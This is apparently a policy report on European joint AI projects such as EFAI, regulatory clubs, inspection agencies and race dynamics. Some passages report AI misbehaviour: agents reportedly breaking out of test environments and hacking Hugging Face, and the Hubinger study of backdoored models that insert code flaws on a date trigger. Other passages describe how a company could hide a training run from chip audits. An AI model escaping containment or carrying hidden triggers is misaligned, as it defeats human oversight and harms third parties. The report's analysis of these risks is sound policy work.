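Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's communiqué, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes it as an open, non-profit research laboratory that combines public computing power with private investment. It is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

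EFAI is starting with more than €1 billion. Private partners have initially committed €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, and AMD, the American chip designer. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public machines. (A GPU is the type of chip that most developers use for AI, and a GPU-hour is one such chip running for an hour.) At an assumed price of €2 an hour, that computing time would be worth €200 million a year, more than the private partners' annual contribution. It is less certain than the private money, because the countries have not yet committed to it and the researchers who now use those machines will not want to lose them.

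EFAI's research aims are unusual for a project that people will compare with OpenAI. It wants to go beyond large language models and take on work that is too slow for venture capital and too expensive for universities. It also wants to keep talent in Europe and generate start-ups. Its apparent forerunner was a planned European Frontier AI Initiative. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists that initiative's early priorities as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), agents, AI for robots and other physical machines, and "world models", which predict how an environment will respond to an action.

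Private investors will evidently fund some long-term research if they have confidence in the person doing it, so the claim that venture capital will not pay for such work is open to doubt. In March 2026 AMI Labs, a Paris start-up that the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded to develop world models, raised about $1 billion from private investors, roughly EFAI's whole starting budget. EFAI may still be useful for less well-known researchers with equally good ideas.

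A small laboratory can plausibly find the next important idea. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips. EFAI could repeat that training run, which took about 670 GPU-hours, 150,000 times a year. Turning the idea into ChatGPT took far more compute, and a different company was able to do it because Google had published the method. EFAI would face a worse version of this problem. If it discovered something better than the transformer and published it, as its commitment to open science implies, American and Chinese companies could scale it up within months.

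Publication does not always send the benefits abroad, though. Researchers at a Munich university helped invent the technique behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and several of them later founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, Germany, which investors valued at more than $3 billion in 2025. The people who make a discovery understand it best and may prefer to stay where they are. This is the better argument for EFAI, but it supports the project as an investment in industry more than as protection against a repeat of June 2026.

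### Who would control EFAI

EFAI's founders intend to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form the EU created in 2022 for joint digital projects. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals. At least three EU countries must take part, and others can join later on fair terms. Private firms and some non-EU countries can also become members, but the participating EU governments must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the others pay. The Commission attends without a vote but can veto decisions about activities paid for from centrally managed EU funds.

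Those rules matter because private partners are providing most of the cash. The partners cannot outvote the governments, but they could still have considerable influence, since the laboratory will want them to renew their funding after five years. AMD would also gain if European researchers got used to writing software for its chips instead of Nvidia's. EFAI has a scientific advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish AI research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

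EFAI meets most of the definition of a joint project. Several governments contribute computing time, and the EDIC rules give them a collective say. Sharing the results is less of an issue than in the American-led plans, because they are to be open to everyone, including countries that contributed nothing. It is less clear that EFAI is a "frontier" project, because it may do first-rate research without training one of the world's most capable models. In that case, it would be more like the original CERN than a project that could replace a supplier.

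CFG had endorsed the earlier Frontier AI Initiative and asked for a clear mission, effective sharing of resources, appropriate security, agile governance, and leaders with both technical and political skill. France, Germany and the Commission were then due to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project under a new name, the launch was at least eight months late, and the laboratory will open more than a year after the original date. That is quick for an intergovernmental body, but it is about as long as one generation of frontier AI models.

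### What else exists

Governments have started several neighbouring projects, most of which supply only one of the things that a frontier developer needs.

The largest is the EU's programme of AI gigafactories, which are data centres big enough to train very large models. The EU opened the competition on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that four sites could each get up to €500 million from the EU and three larger ones up to €1 billion each, for a total of up to €5 billion. Consortia of technology companies, investors and public bodies had until 12 November to apply. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and each site should be running within 18 months of its contract being signed.

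The programme is supposed to reach €30 billion, mostly from other sources. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was committed when the competition opened and that the chips would still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The gigafactories are shared infrastructure, like EuroHPC's supercomputers, and not a joint project, but a joint project could use them.

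One German programme relies on competition instead of pooling resources. TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026) describes Next Frontier AI, which the German innovation agency SPRIND set up in May 2026 to create frontier laboratories in Europe. The €125m would pay for a few promising start-ups but not for a large training run by each of them. In February 2026 Germany also signed a declaration on AI with Canada and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. The alliance is a framework for cooperation between the two governments and has no joint laboratory so far.

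The European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), which brings together research institutes from 17 countries, includes more countries than EFAI but has a looser structure. In November 2026 it won a Commission competition to pilot a virtual institute under the EU's RAISE programme, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). ELAI's only Polish member is IDEAS, Sankowski's institute, which now has links to two pan-European AI laboratories that started within a month of each other.

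Europe therefore has one body for long-term research, another for academic collaboration, several organisations for data centres, and national funding for start-ups. Trying several approaches makes sense when nobody knows which will work. But these programmes will compete for the same few hundred researchers, and the usual argument for a joint project is that a frontier model needs everything in one place.

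### The size of the gap

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours a year is the same as about 11,400 chips running constantly. The type of chip is important, because the best chips of 2026 are several times faster than those of 2022. Even so, a simple count gives a fair idea of the scale:

| Facility | AI chips | Multiple of EFAI's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI's planned computing time | 11,400 | 1 |
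| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 2 |
| A planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 9 |
| Colossus 2, United States | about 500,000 | 44 |

The last figure is a rough calculation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI growth, estimated in September 2026 that Elon Musk's Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation, with 946 megawatts of power for its computers. A chip in a recent Nvidia system uses about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Colossus 2 is only one site owned by one company.

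EFAI could train models that were impressive in 2024. Its annual allocation would cover about 36 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or three the size of the run for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took about 31 million. If EFAI used a whole year's allocation to train one model, with H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, it would reach about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. EFAI's largest possible run in its first year would therefore be less than a third the size of one that an American company finished two years earlier, and a seventh of the level at which Forethought's treaty would require permission.

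In practice, EFAI could not spend everything on one training run. Developers use most of their research compute on experiments to find out what works before they train a large model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI did this in 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and only a small part of that on the final training of the models it released.

The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued and EFAI kept the same chips, its allocation would shrink by a factor of about 39 relative to newly sold capacity between its first year and its fifth. Replacing old chips with new ones would reduce the loss, so members should promise an amount of computation that grows each year rather than a fixed number of hours.

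The Oxford *Blueprint* and CFG's plan date from 2025, and their benchmarks for what counts as competitive need updating. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft forecast combined capital spending of roughly $650 billion for the year, most of it related to AI. That is about twice the *Blueprint*'s 2025 figure for American AI infrastructure. Industry estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity in 2025 ranged from about $35 billion to $60 billion. CFG's three-year budget would now buy roughly one data centre the size of Colossus 2, with little left for electricity or staff.

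Europe could afford CFG's plan, which would cost the seven EFAI countries around 0.1% a year of their combined GDP of about €12 trillion if nobody else contributed. EFAI's cash and computing time together come to about €400 million a year, or around 0.003% of GDP, if its first €1 billion lasts for five years. That is one twenty-fifth of the annual cost of CFG's plan. Governments have accepted the argument from dependence in their speeches, but so far they have provided only enough funding for a good research laboratory.

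Aiming below the frontier would be cheaper and might be enough. As costs fall, a project could stay a year or two behind and still give its members an acceptable substitute if a supplier cut them off. This would be a reasonable goal for hospitals and tax offices, but it would not satisfy the armed forces or give members any influence over how the most capable systems behave.

### Bargaining and borrowing instead of building

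Some critics of a middle-power project agree that dependence is a problem but think there are cheaper remedies. One is to use control of the chip supply chain as leverage. The familiar example is the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, but other countries also make supplies they could withhold. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the specialised memory in AI chips. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for the most advanced production lines, and the German company Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors in ASML's best machines.

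China showed in 2025 that this kind of pressure can work on the United States. It restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which American factories need for magnets, and within months the United States had lowered some tariffs and suspended a new export rule in return for supplies. But China was willing to suffer a trade war and, unlike South Korea, Japan and Germany, does not need American troops for its defence. These three countries would also have to act together, and only two of these supply-chain positions belong to members of EFAI.

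Leverage is therefore better suited to modest demands. Middle powers are unlikely to win a veto over American training runs by threatening to withhold memory chips. They might get a promise of 12 months' notice before any cut-off, or an agreement to keep a copy of a model's weights in a secure data centre on their own territory. That would move them from the first row of the earlier table to the second at almost no cost. However, a promise from one administration may not bind the next, as the British found in 1946.

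The other cheap remedy is to use open models, whose weights anyone can download. Once a government has them, nobody can take them back. The best open models come from China and are only some months behind the frontier. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and by early December it was the highest-ranked open model on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Running such models takes far less hardware than training them. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, fits on 16 chips, so EFAI's allocation could run about 700 copies, each serving many users.

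For most purposes, using open-weight Chinese models solves the problem of a sudden cut-off at a small fraction of the price of a joint project. But it leaves a country dependent on Chinese companies continuing to release their weights, and they may not. Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without the weights. A government also can't easily check that a foreign model has no hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024, and the usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. It would be unwise to let a foreign model write software for a power station, though a government might reasonably use one to summarise planning applications.

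A joint laboratory could do useful work on this basis without joining the race at the frontier. It could test open models for hidden behaviour, train them further on European data, and keep them ready as substitutes. This would take far less compute than training a model from scratch, but the members would have to accept being a few months behind indefinitely, which is awkward for governments to announce.

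### Whether 2027 is too late

All of these plans assume there is enough time to carry them out. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, and everyone who worked on the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. EFAI is due to open in the second quarter of that year, so if the forecast is right, it will still be getting started when the leading companies hand their research over to AI.

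The argument that this makes the laboratory pointless is that once AI can do AI research, a company's progress will depend less on how many good scientists it employs and more on how many copies of its models it can run. Running copies takes chips, and the leaders have at least 40 times as many. Better models would also speed up development of the next ones, so a project that started two years behind would fall further behind every month. Europe's researchers, its main asset, would lose much of their value just as Europe had found a way to keep them at home.

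In Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), an EU envoy gives Europe slightly longer to catch up, 12 to 18 months. Counted from the end of November 2026, that deadline falls between November 2027 and May 2028. By then, EFAI would have been open for about a year at most. A gigafactory contracted in the spring of 2027 that took the full 18 months would open in the autumn of 2028, after the deadline.

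Newcomers have caught up quickly before. xAI announced its formation in July 2023 and released Grok 3, which was close to the best models then available, 19 months later. DeepSeek, founded the same month, took about as long to catch up. But xAI had raised some $12 billion by then and had built a data centre with 100,000 chips in four months, and DeepSeek got its chips and many of its engineers from a hedge fund. A project with EFAI's budget that started in mid-2027 would be unlikely to match that pace. With ten times the budget, it might reach the frontier around the end of 2028, provided that AI progress had not become much faster.

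Many forecasters expect a longer wait. In a November 2026 debate, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. Their median answer was 2050. That milestone is more demanding than automating AI research, so the two sets of dates are not directly comparable, and the poll predates much of the year's progress in mathematics. Still, a government that treated 2027 as certain would be ignoring many well-informed people.

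If Erdil is right, a laboratory that opens in 2027 has more than a decade to become good, so it would make sense for governments to be as patient with it as they had to be with Airbus. If the AI Futures Project is right, governments would get more from measures that work immediately, such as a tested open model, a contract that guarantees notice, and as many chips as they can buy. Chips are useful on either forecast, since they can train a European model or run someone else's. The gigafactories may therefore matter more to European independence than EFAI does, yet governments had committed about €1 billion out of €30 billion for them.

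## The alternative: common rules and inspection without joint development

Governments can also try to control frontier AI by forming a regulatory club and leaving development to companies. This would cost far less than a laboratory and could begin with existing companies. But members would be regulating work done by others, mostly in the United States and China.

### From threshold to penalty

The members first need a way to tell a frontier training run from an ordinary one. Governments use compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities, which developers often discover only after training. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which about 100,000 H100 chips could do in a month. He expects the threshold to rise over time, so that it covers only a few new systems. The MAGIC proposal would instead lower its cap as algorithms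 improve. A rising threshold keeps regulators' attention on the newest models, but within a few years a developer could build the equivalent of today's most dangerous model without telling anyone.

A company planning a training run above the threshold would notify its government beforehand. Belfield expects governments to ask for more as models become more dangerous. The company might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants already do. Eventually it might need permission to start, as it would for a rocket launch. The company would also have to show that it could protect the model's weights from theft.

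Auditors would get regular, anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, to help catch unreported training runs. They could check the reports by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that is busy with other work can't answer in time, so a late answer may point to a hidden run. The auditor learns only that the chip is busy, which protects trade secrets. But serving customers also keeps a chip busy, so a company could pass off a training run as customer traffic unless the auditors had other evidence. Inspectors might later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

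Before release, independent testers such as government AI institutes would examine the model, perhaps with access to its weights. If they were not satisfied, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Some accidents, however, could happen before this review. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of its testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. To prevent such accidents, the rules would have to cover a company's own tests and internal use.

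A regulator could halt a training run that broke the rules and punish both the developer and the data centre. Belfield relies most on a penalty that would stop the developer from accumulating advanced chips, without which it would soon fall behind.

### What governments already have

When Belfield finished his plan in September 2024, an executive order by President Biden required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act now comes closest to the full sequence. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

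| Step | In place in late 2026 | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU, 10²⁶ in a California law | One threshold for all members |
| Reporting | Notice of large models in the EU; reports of serious incidents in the EU and California | A risk assessment before every large run |
| Testing before release | Developers test their own models; outside tests are mostly voluntary | A regulator's approval, based on independent tests |
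| Inspection | The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model | Audits of data centres and chips, including by foreign inspectors |
| Penalties | Fines under domestic law | No advanced chips for countries without certified rules |

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company would have been about $12 billion in 2025. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, caps fines at $1 million per violation, a negligible amount for a large developer.

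The US federal government relies on voluntary early access to new models. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency defines a classified threshold for hacking ability and shares it with developers. A threshold based on ability is better in principle than one based on compute, but other countries can't adopt this one without seeing it.

Since 2023, Chinese developers have needed a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, although it mostly covers what the chatbot may say. On 14 September 2026, the authorities released a third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated list of risks and recommended countermeasures (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*).

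Neither the EU nor the United States requires a developer to get permission before a training run, and no international body inspects data centres. Governments have the first and last steps in the sequence, but lack most of the steps that would let them stop a dangerous run in time.

### An inspection agency

Domestic rules do little to reassure other countries. Neither Washington nor Beijing has any reason to trust the other's regulator when it says that a domestic company has passed its tests. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise the national regimes and monitor them. Its two jobs, like the IAEA's, would be to promote research and help members share the benefits of AI, and to develop safeguards and check that members follow them.

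The agency would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes would evaluate frontier models, agree on safeguards at the international AI summits, begin monitoring compliance, and finally pilot audits and inspections of data centres. The network's members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It works to make tests comparable between countries and has no inspectors.

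The IAEA's history suggests that an AI inspection agency would need the right to visit data centres that a government had not declared. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but missed a weapons programme that came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. A 1997 protocol gave inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The biggest data centres are easy to find because they use as much electricity as a city. It would be harder to spot a forbidden training run inside a declared data centre that did ordinary work most of the time.

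### Chips in return for restraint

Inspection works better if countries want to pass it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered states access to civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. Belfield's second proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement, would offer a similar trade. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips.

Members would start by giving every such chip a unique number and entering it in a register. They would then record each change of owner and audit some of the chips at random. Later chips might contain features that reveal their location or make tampering easier to detect. The concentration of the chip industry helps because a country that lost access would find few other suppliers. Belfield notes that each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers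 worldwide, far more than at many steps in the AI supply chain.

This would put the most pressure on countries that import their chips, such as India or Brazil. It would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and China, which is building its own factories. The two countries that do most frontier development would therefore have the least to lose by breaking the agreement.

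The United States would also have to supply chips to every certified country, even during a trade dispute with one of them. If it kept using chips as a bargaining tool, other governments could pass every inspection and still be denied chips, so they would have little reason to submit to the rules.

### A halt for everyone

Both of Belfield's proposals let frontier development continue under supervision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, propose to stop frontier development. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training runs until development could resume without catastrophic risk. People could keep using current, safe AI. This would resemble MAGIC's moratorium, but without an exemption for an international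 laboratory.

The coalition would also restrict research, since better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limit. The ban would cover work that leads towards superintelligence and work that makes violations harder to detect, such as methods for training a large model across many small, scattered sites. Research would be much harder to monitor than data centres, because a researcher might need only a new idea and a few chips, and some of the banned work would look like ordinary computer science. The draft combines legal prohibitions with several kinds of verification because the two leading members would not trust each other.

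An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), combined principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The chemical convention is the better model for a general halt because it bans the weapons for every member and has inspectors to check, whereas the nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons while they negotiated disarmament. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in 2023. But chemical weapons had limited military value by then and no commercial value, so the great powers gave up much less than they would by halting AI.

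### The September 2026 statement

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for international oversight on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. It was supported by 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission; the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya; and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The number of countries rose to 21 a day later and to 26 by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

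*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. The leaders don't promise laws that would make the testing mandatory. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. This institution would resemble Belfield's agency, but it has no stated power to inspect or punish.

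The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing on 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The American and Chinese positions became clear the next day, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of frontier AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

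China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and safety, according to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Beijing is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. This position is more encouraging than the American one, but it is easy to state while Washington blocks any UN oversight body, and it doesn't show that China would admit inspectors.

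The Associated Press reported that the two governments did agree on one small step that week, a channel for AI incidents. Incident reporting is probably the easiest part of a club to set up. A state that warns others about an accident gives up little and may want similar warnings from them.

France, Britain and Japan signed a second text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. Nine governments signed it with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. The developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models and to maintain a way to shut models down, even during training and internal use. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The declaration contains no penalties, and its other promises are weaker. Companies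 will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the signatories will consider whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents "would help".

A club without the United States could still influence American companies. The EU applies its rules to any model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it, and few companies would want to give that market up. But this gives the EU much less leverage over models that a company uses only in its own research than over products. Britain hopes to bring the United States in. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement next year, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

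### Whether a "CERN for AI" is a distraction

Some advocates of binding rules think that the idea of a joint laboratory does harm by drawing attention away from an inspection agency. Their argument assumes that the world may have only a few years to prevent a catastrophe, and that it lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. If so, any "CERN for AI" that governments build is likely to be a new laboratory trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. These advocates think a pause combined with a merger of all the leading developers would do much more, but that the companies' heads would never agree to it. They therefore want governments to agree now on "red lines", things that no developer may do, and to set up an agency to enforce them afterwards.

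These critics can point to growing support for rules. The Center on International Cooperation notes that speakers from 128 delegations mentioned AI in that September's General Assembly debate, up from five delegations four years earlier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both called for measures that don't require a joint laboratory. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for systems to verify what frontier models can do, and that Altman called for common standards.

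The precedents for agreeing on rules first are mixed. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987 and tightened it as the science improved. But the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its inspectors had gained experience by the time the treaty required inspections. The IAEA's history favours setting up an inspection agency early, even with few powers.

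A joint laboratory and an inspection agency would compete for ministers' time and for the few people who understand frontier training, but not much for money. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear inspections worldwide, about one seventieth of the annual budget that CFG wants for a European laboratory.

Supporters of a joint laboratory reply that regulators who have never trained a frontier model won't know what to look for. The panel behind the 1946 atomic plan had the same worry about a body that only enforced rules. In a more recent example of the problem, the American aviation regulator left much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees and failed to grasp the danger of a new flight-control system. These failures contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. But aviation and drug regulators don't build aircraft or medicines. They need experienced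 staff and a legal right to information. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models from several companies without developing a rival model, though it depends on the companies' consent. An AI regulator would also benefit from enough compute to repeat experiments, which is far less than it would need to train a frontier model.

The argument from bargaining power is stronger. If a country's hospitals and banks depend on one company's model, its regulator will hesitate to ban the next version, and the company knows this. The regulator's threat to refuse approval is more credible when the country has an acceptable substitute. A joint laboratory could provide one, but so could an open model that the country had already tested, and more cheaply.

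Owning a laboratory could also make governments more lenient. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, and France was open about wanting to protect Mistral. The EU adopted rules anyway. All three countries are now founders of EFAI. If EFAI produced a model that their industries relied on, their governments would have another reason to resist strict tests.

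### Combining the two

The obvious safeguard is to separate the laboratory from the inspectors. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency up in 1974, after years of complaints that it was too easy on the industry. A joint laboratory could share research and lend experts to an inspection agency, but it should have to pass the same inspections as a private company.

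A public laboratory could also help inspectors learn their job. The audits that Belfield describes are untested on a large international scale, and companies may be reluctant to go first. Governments could test the usage reports and chip challenges on the public supercomputers that EFAI plans to use, where they don't need a company's permission. They could then show companies how much work an audit involves and whether it exposes secrets.

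Whether an inspection agency or a joint laboratory has to come first depends on the design. A monopoly project needs inspection before it can do anything useful, because otherwise its members would give up their own frontier training while others carried on in secret. An allied partnership like Belfield's could start without an inspection agency, but reassuring China would then be harder. A European laboratory needs no agency, and EFAI will open without one. A regulatory club doesn't need a joint laboratory, but it needs people who can judge a safety case, and it needs the cooperation of the countries where companies train their models.

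Some governments are working on both joint development and common rules. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November, covers cooperation on compute and international governance. Within eleven weeks, Finland and the Netherlands backed the September appeal, signed the Paris Declaration and helped to launch EFAI. The EFAI laboratory has more than €1 billion and an opening date, while the proposed international institution is still something to "explore".

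## Whether joint development would make AI safer

Supporters of a joint project argue that developers who merge no longer have to race one another. They say the merged project would have more chips and researchers than anyone left outside, and therefore a larger lead. It could then slow down at dangerous moments, and its member governments would make sure that it did. Each claim depends on the one before, and if the project did not use its lead to be more cautious, it would only bring dangerous AI sooner.

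### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple game theory model to show why competition might make developers careless. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

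Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have the same safety level, s, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

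With five teams, and with μ and enmity both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/5 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the five merge into two, each chooses 1/2 and the chance falls to 50%. The paper's other formulas cover teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With μ still at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
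|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of μ and are not forecasts. A higher μ, which means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking, lowers all of them. The model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers risk. Risk falls when there are fewer teams and when they mind less about losing. More surprisingly, risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

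Adding teams can slightly reduce the risk in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. This is because only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

### What the model implies for mergers

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. In their model, however, a merged team draws its capability from the same range as any single team, whereas a real merged project would have all its members' chips and staff. The case in which every team's capability is public is more useful here, because the leader's safety level then equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

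If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and an enmity of 1, the leader is ahead by 0.1 and its safety level is only 10%. If the top two merge, their lead over the remaining team is at least 0.4 and their safety level at least 40%. But if the second and third merge and reach 0.85, the leader's safety level drops to 5%. Merging the leaders therefore makes the winner more careful, but merging the runners-up makes it less careful if it brings them closer to the leader. By this reasoning, Goldstein and Salib's joint American and Chinese laboratory would improve safety more than any other merger of two developers.

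The model also assumes that a team can eliminate all risk by working slowly enough, so a team with no rivals would do so. With real AI, some risk may remain however slowly the developer works, and a merger would not remove it.

### Competition between companies

Some recent evidence suggests that companies find it hard to slow down alone. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, was examining Anthropic's internal data at the time. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Competition is the obvious explanation, although Anthropic was about to sell shares and so had other reasons to move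 fast.

Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to a critic, where he defends a "race to the top" in which a responsible company at the frontier shows what is possible and the others have to follow. The critic had pointed out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility, but it is roughly what the race model would predict for a company with close rivals.

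Forethought's 2024 note on whether the West should have just one AGI project lists other ways rivalry might help. Companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. But customers mostly notice visible faults, such as a coding agent deleting files, and can't tell whether a model would behave differently if it thought nobody was watching.

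Accidents can also make companies more careful. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that after AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety. So companies can be somewhat cautious even while competing, at least after a public embarrassment.

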